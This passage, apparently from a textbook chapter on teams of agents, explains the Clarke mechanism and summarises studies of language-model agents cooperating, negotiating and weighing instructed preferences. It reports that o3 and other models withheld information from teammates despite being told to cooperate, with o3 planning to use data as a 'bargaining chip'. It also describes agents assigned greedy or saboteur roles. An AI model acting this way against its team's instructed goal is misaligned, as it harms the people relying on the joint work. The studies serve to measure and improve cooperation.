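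An agent can also mislead its teammates through its behaviour, but it usually has to give something up to do so. Suppose the carpenter mildly enjoys carrying bricks and gives up 1 point a day by refusing to do it. If five days of refusal convince its teammates to give it work worth half a point more per day for the next 20 days, it loses 5 points and gains 10. The team can ensure that an agent would gain less from this pretence by continuing to update its estimates instead of fixing them after a short trial.

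If members can pay each other or the team, a charge can make honest reporting each member's best choice. Each member pays the amount by which its report lowers the total value the others get. Economists call this the *Clarke mechanism*. In the ten-room house, the carpenter got plan A by exaggerating. Plan A is really worth 5 to it, and plan B is worth 2. The electrician and the mason together get 6 − 6 = 0 from plan A and 2 + 3 = 5 from plan B, so the carpenter would have to pay 5. That would leave it with 0, while an honest report would have given it 2.

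The charge makes members honest, but it does not protect the worst-off member. If all three are honest, the crew chooses plan B because of the mason's report. The carpenter and the electrician together would get 11 from plan A but only 4 from plan B, so the mason owes the difference of 7 and ends up with 3 − 7 = −4. That is better than the −6 it would get under plan A, but still the lowest result in the crew. The others cannot simply refund the 7, because the mason could then exaggerate its dislike of any plan for free.

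## Teams of language-model agents

A fireboss in the forest-fire simulation weighs its neighbours' losses by a number its designer set in a formula. An agent built on a language model usually gets its goal and preferences as written instructions. An instruction such as "Finish the house on time, but try to get an open kitchen" gives no mixing factor, so two models may weigh its two halves differently. Models also acquire tendencies in training, such as a habit of bargaining, which can affect a team even if nobody has assigned its members any preferences.

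### Helping when it costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave agents a joint goal and no individual preferences, so any reluctance to help must come from the models. Ten agents work for an invented company for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task needs four of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. The agents start with different pieces, and a public directory shows who has what. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes. Sending carries no penalty, and the sender keeps its own copy.

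This setup has two objectives:

- Agent i's own payoff is Rᵢ, which is $10,000 for each task it submits.
- The instructed objective is W = R₁ + … + R₁₀, because the instructions tell every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

Sending a piece to a colleague doesn't change the sender's Rᵢ, but it raises W if the colleague can then finish a task. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch the *instruction–utility gap*. Nobody gains by withholding a piece, so the situation is not a social dilemma and the threshold for α is 0. An agent that gives the joint goal any weight should send the piece.

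The best strategy is also simple. Agents ask for every piece they lack, send whatever colleagues ask for, and submit tasks as soon as they can. Pieces requested in one round are available in the next, so each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds. Over the whole run, that makes 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks for the team. A scripted team that followed this strategy finished 204, because its agents already held some of the pieces for later tasks.

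Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, with the same model behind all ten agents and five runs per model. They also ran two partly automated versions to separate unwillingness from inability. In one, a program asks for every missing piece on the agents' behalf, so a low result should mean that agents do not send what colleagues need. In the other, a program truthfully answers every request, so a low result should mean that agents fail to ask or to submit. The table gives tasks finished as a share of the scripted team's 204:

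| Model | Ordinary play | Automated requests | Automated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests readily but was bad at making them. OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern. They did almost perfectly when a program answered their requests, and badly when they had to answer requests themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models could do the work but did not cooperate.

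The reasoning that agents wrote down before acting supports this for o3. In 39% of its notes, o3 planned to withhold information, use it as leverage or put its own tasks first. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. It also planned to wait for replies before sending anything, which stalls a team if every agent does it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never reasoned this way.

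The evidence is weaker for GPT-5-mini, with 8% of such notes, and weakest for o3-mini, with 0.1%. Oddly, o3-mini's result fell from 50% to 17% when a program took over the asking, which should have made the job easier. Its agents still answered about three quarters of requests, but they submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had every piece, compared with 95% in ordinary play. The many automatic requests may have distracted them from their own tasks. The automated versions therefore do not separate unwillingness from inability as cleanly as intended, and a low score in them does not prove that a model refuses to share.

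### Three ways to get more help

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes. They spelled out the best strategy in the instructions, paid the sender a bonus of $1,000 for each piece it shared, or hid colleagues' revenues and other public information from the agents. The table gives the number of tasks finished:

| Model | Ordinary play | Strategy spelled out | Bonus for sending | Information hidden |
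|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The researchers interpret the results to mean that clear instructions help models that are unable to cooperate and bonuses help models that are unwilling. This fits o3, which nearly tripled its output with the bonus, but not GPT-5-mini or o3-mini. The researchers also class those two models as unwilling, yet both gained more from instructions than from the bonus. This is probably because the instructions also told agents to send whatever colleagues asked for, which left less room to interpret "cooperate" as permission to bargain.

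Spelling out the strategy helped every model and cost nothing, which makes it a good first option for designers. GPT-5.6 Sol similarly did much better in NormGym once researchers told it the hidden rule. The bonus is more expensive than it looks, because a task can need up to four pieces from colleagues, bringing its bonuses to as much as $4,000, or 40% of its revenue. Hiding information improved most models but made Claude Sonnet 4 worse. Yadav and colleagues suggest that good cooperators may use public information about progress to coordinate.

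Increasing the team from 10 to 20 agents doubled the maximum number of tasks to 400, but DeepSeek-R1 finished no more than it had with 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scaled better, finishing 293 tasks.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its result (r = 0.16). The comparison of o3 with the weaker o3-mini is striking, but eight models are too few to rule out a correlation. All eight have newer successors, which may behave differently.

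### Negotiating with secret scores

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) gave agents individual preferences as well as a joint goal. In one version of its game, six parties need to agree on a deal for a coastal sports zone near Aberdeen, but they want different terms. The parties are the company that wants to build the zone, the ministry that would fund it, an environmental group, a workers' union, the city's governor and the neighbouring cities.

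The rules are as follows:

1. The parties must settle five issues, such as the size of the government grant and the effect on wildlife. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.
2. Each agent has secret scores for the options, which add up to at most 100 for a whole deal. The company gets 35 points for a grant of £2 billion, 29 for £1.5 billion, 20 for £1 billion and 0 for no grant.
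3. Each agent has a minimum score. The company's is 55.
4. The company opens with its favourite deal. The agents then speak one at a time for 24 rounds, and each sees the last six messages. They may argue for options but may not reveal their scores.
5. The company proposes a final deal, which succeeds if it meets the minimum of at least five agents, including the company and the ministry. In the basic game, 55 of the 720 deals do so, and 12 satisfy all six agents.

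The minimum resembles the limit in partial cooperation, except that a deal can pass when one of the four other agents falls below it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues describe an agent's attitude with a weighted sum. Among the deals that exceed its own minimum, agent i looks for the deal π with the highest value of

wᵢSᵢ(π) + the sum of wⱼSⱼ*(π) over all other agents j,

where Sᵢ is its own score and Sⱼ* is its guess at agent j's score. They tested three attitudes:

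| Attitude | Weight on its own score | Weight on the others' scores | Value of having no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | No higher than on anyone else's | Positive | Its minimum score |
| Greedy | Much higher than on anyone else's | Low | Its minimum score |
| Saboteur | Much higher than on anyone else's | Negative for its victim | More than 100 |

The models are not shown these weights. A cooperative agent is told to aim for a balanced deal, and a greedy one to get as much as possible while still reaching an agreement. The scores and attitudes are both assigned, so these experiments measure how a model carries out a role, not the preferences it would have without one.

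### What one greedy agent does to the group

GPT-4 played each version about 20 times, with these results:

| Team | Successful deals | Deals that satisfy all six |
|---|---|---|
| All six cooperative | 81% | 33% |
| One greedy agent that wants limits on the project | 57% | 30% |
| Two greedy agents that benefit from the project | 65% | 15% |
| Greedy company | 27% | 9% |
| Saboteur that picks its own victim | 63% | – |
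| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% | – |

Even the fully cooperative team left one agent below its minimum in 48% of games, more than half of its successes. A designer who wants to guarantee every member its minimum should count only the deals in the last column.

With one greedy agent, the success rate fell from 81% to 57%, but there were so few games that chance could explain the difference. With a greedy company, the rate fell to 27%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company makes the final proposal, so nobody can correct it if it asks for too much.

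Being greedy can pay off for an ordinary member. In one game, the agents converged on the deal that gave the greedy agent its highest score, because the cooperative agents kept giving way. But they can give away too much. In another game, all agents seemed to agree on what the environmental group wanted, and the company proposed the following deal:

| Issue | Option in the final deal | Company's score |
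|---|---|---|
| Grant | £1.5 billion | 29 |
| Location | Onshore | 0 |
| Wildlife | Improve conditions | 0 |
| Compensation to other cities | £200 million | 10 |
| Jobs for union members | Half | 10 |
| Total | | 49 |

The company's minimum was 55. It would have received a bonus of 10 if all six had agreed, and it proposed the deal hoping to persuade two of the others. A short program that adds up each agent's scores could catch such a proposal before the agent makes it, which is more reliable than asking a language model to keep to its own minimum.

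A greedy agent ruins some deals, so it benefits on average only if it gains enough from the deals that succeed. Every agent gets its minimum when there is no deal, so only the points above the minimum matter. If an ordinary member's greed lowers the success rate from 81% to 57%, its points above the minimum in a successful deal must rise by a factor of more than 81/57, or about 1.42. If the company is the greedy agent, the success rate falls to 27% and the factor is 81/27 = 3. Suppose an agent has a minimum of 50 and gets 70 in a typical deal with cooperative teammates. To benefit from greed, it would need more than 78 as an ordinary member and more than 110 as the company, which is impossible because the maximum score is 100.

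The saboteurs did less damage than the greedy company. Their proposals were so different that the other agents often noticed and stuck to what the majority wanted. Saboteurs were more effective when they had an assigned victim and shared some preferences with the company and the ministry, because the three could then form a coalition. The victim scored lower in the final deal. The comparison with the cooperative team is slightly unfair, because a deal with a saboteur has to satisfy all five other agents, while the cooperative team's deal could leave any one of four members unsatisfied.

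### What the agents needed to reach a deal

The scores were secret, so the agents had to guess what their teammates wanted. Before the negotiation started, GPT-4 correctly guessed 61% of the other parties' favourite options from the parties' descriptions alone, while GPT-3.5 guessed 42%. When Abdelnabi and colleagues removed the instruction to think about the others' preferences, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 60%. The instruction should also help other teams whose members do not state their preferences.

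A weak teammate can also ruin a deal without being greedy. A team of GPT-4 agents with GPT-3.5 in the role of the company succeeded in only 50% of games, because GPT-3.5 often miscalculated and proposed deals below its own minimum. Higher minimums also made it harder for the agents to negotiate a deal. When the higher minimums reduced the number of acceptable deals from 55 to 17, the success rate of an all-GPT-4 team fell from 81% to 30%.

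These scores are old and may be too high. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with other models, including GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Small, and found errors in the original evaluation code. The company should get its bonus only when all six agree, but the code lowered the company's minimum by 10 in every game, so the deal worth 49 to the company would meet its minimum. If the company failed to make a valid final proposal, the code also counted its last valid proposal instead.

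Carrasco Pollo and colleagues confirmed that models act greedily or destructively when instructed to, and that this harms the group. But they found that models performed inconsistently across the games, so a designer cannot use these games to determine which model negotiates best. All five original games also involve a construction project. The general finding about greedy agents is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages.

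### Predicting teamwork from economic games

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested whether short economic games can reveal a model's tendencies, so that a designer can choose a model for a team without first running a whole project. They had 41 open-weight models play six games in two groups of five. The agents knew the rules and payoffs but had no assigned preferences, so their choices reflect the models' own tendencies.

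The same models then worked on a research project. Four small teams of agents analysed data one after another and wrote a report, and all four paid for their work from a shared budget. Another language model rated each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. Kumar and colleagues estimated how these ratings change when a model shows one standard deviation more of a certain behaviour in the games, taking into account its size and its scores on general tests:

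| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the least diligent agent determines everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributions to prevent a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Use of a shared stock to improve one's own work | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Extraction from a common resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | No clear effect |
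| The same extraction, when agents can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contributions to the group's pool | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Behaviour in games therefore predicts something about teamwork, but cooperative models do not do better on every measure. Models that contributed more to their group's pool wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that took more from a common resource wrote reports that scored higher on quality. Only use of the shared stock has the same sign in all three columns.

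Even this behaviour is hard to interpret as selfishness. In that game, each of the ten agents takes w units, from 0 to 10, out of a stock of 200 and produces work of quality w/10. A group's output is the product of its five members' qualities, times 1,000, times the share of the stock that is left. If both groups produce at least 50, each agent gets 20 − w, and otherwise it loses w. The outcomes when all ten agents take the same amount are:

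| Units each agent takes | Output of each group | Payoff of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 54 | 14 |
| 10 | 500 | 10 |

Taking 10 is wasteful, but taking 5 makes the project fail. A low average may therefore come from agents that avoid waste or from agents that do too little for the team to succeed.

The two rows about extraction from a common resource need similar caution. A model probably behaves much the same in both versions of the game, so the two effects on quality largely cancel out, and a model that extracts more in both would gain only about 0.651 − 0.520 = 0.13. The estimates are also less certain than 3,473 observations would suggest, because all the information about tendencies comes from 41 models, which the analysis describes with six game results and five other characteristics. Kumar and colleagues present their results as associations and do not claim that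 cooperative tendencies cause better reports.

In the games, asking agents to reason about what the others think moved them closer to the best result for the group. In the research project, the same instruction made reports slightly more complete but no more accurate and no better in quality.

A round of all six games takes about 1.5 minutes, while a single research project takes about 10. The games can help a designer shortlist models, but the final choice should depend on how the models do in the team's actual work.

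### How closely agents follow the weights in their instructions

For a team with individual preferences, a designer also needs to know whether an agent will weigh them as instructed. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, measured this in October 2026 with three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They assume that an agent values an outcome at

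θₘ[(1 − λ)X + λY] − θₑq|X − Y| + θₑₙᵥE.

Here X is the agent's own money, Y is its partner's money, and E is the effect on the environment, which does not affect either player's income. The weights θₘ, θₑq and θₑₙᵥ apply to money, inequality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. The paper writes λ as θₐ. If the agent does not care about inequality, this is the formula that combines α and λ, with the environment in place of the joint goal and θₑₙᵥ in place of α.

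The agents played three games, each lasting one to five rounds, with a scripted partner. In the first, a public goods game, contributing costs the agent money but gives the partner a larger amount. In the second, both lose money if they contribute too little. In the third, they use a resource that can run out. The agents knew the partner's strategy in advance, so wrong guesses about the partner should not affect the results much.

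An agent may contribute little because it is selfish, or because it plans badly or makes a mistake. Villin and Dimitrakakis faced a similar problem when they inferred altruism from behaviour. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate the weights together with several sources of error, such as short-sightedness, a habit of repeating the last move, and random slips. Another parameter, β, determines how consistently the agent picks the better option. If one of two options is better by 0.1, an agent with β = 20 picks it 88% of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it 62% of the time.

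The researchers first observed the models without any instructions about preferences. In one-off questions about how to divide money, all three models gave their own and the other person's money about equal weight, with λ near 0.5, but in all three games λ was close to 0. The models also gave the environment much less weight in the games than in the questions.

This difference can reverse a prediction. Suppose each token that an agent contributes returns 0.4 to the agent and gives 0.8 to its partner. With λ = 0.5, contributing a token is worth 0.5 × (0.4 − 1) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1, so the agent should contribute everything. With λ = 0, it is worth −0.6, so the agent should contribute nothing. A designer who relied on the questions would wrongly expect the agent to contribute.

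Abels and colleagues then described 24 different sets of priorities to the models in words and compared the intended weights with the weights that best explained the models' choices:

| Weight | Intended | Estimated from games | Estimated from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the weight on money (λ) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| The same | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money (θₘ) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
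| The same | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Environment (θₑₙᵥ) | 1 | 0.88, 0.99 and 0.42 | 0.95 |

Agents that were indifferent to their partner by default became almost fully altruistic when instructed to, so the selfish tendency is not fixed. But instructions worked much better for extreme priorities than for a balance between them. In the games, agents meant to give money a third of the weight behaved on average almost like those meant to give it half. These averages combine agents whose other priorities differed, so the models may still distinguish some of the descriptions.

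The last row is the most worrying for a team with a joint goal. Agents that should have cared only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the game about a shared loss, but only 0.42 in the game about a limited resource. The same wording can produce a different mixing factor in a different task. Part of the difference may come from estimation error, since the weights are harder to tell apart in some games.

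The departures were partly systematic. The estimated weights predicted new choices in the same game better than the intended weights did, even when both predictions allowed for the agent's errors. Estimates from one game also predicted choices in another about as accurately as the instructions did, and often more accurately. A designer can therefore learn as much about an agent's priorities by watching it in a similar task as by reading its instructions, and more than by asking it questions.

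The agents in this study played short games with one scripted partner, and each set of priorities had only one wording. A different wording might have produced a better balance. Still, the results suggest that describing a scheme to four language models is not enough to set up one as finely graded as the best scheme from the chord task.

A designer can estimate an agent's α during the team's own work and then adjust the instructions. Suppose a language model plays the carpenter. During a trial project, the designer offers it several chances to give up 1 point of its own preferences for a gain of g in the shared reward. By the threshold formula, the carpenter should accept when its α is greater than 1/(1 + g). If it refuses when g is 1 and accepts when g is 2, its α is between 0.33 and 0.5. If the team needs an α above 0.6, the designer can reword the instructions and repeat the trial, or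 replace the request for balance with an explicit rule about when the joint goal comes first.
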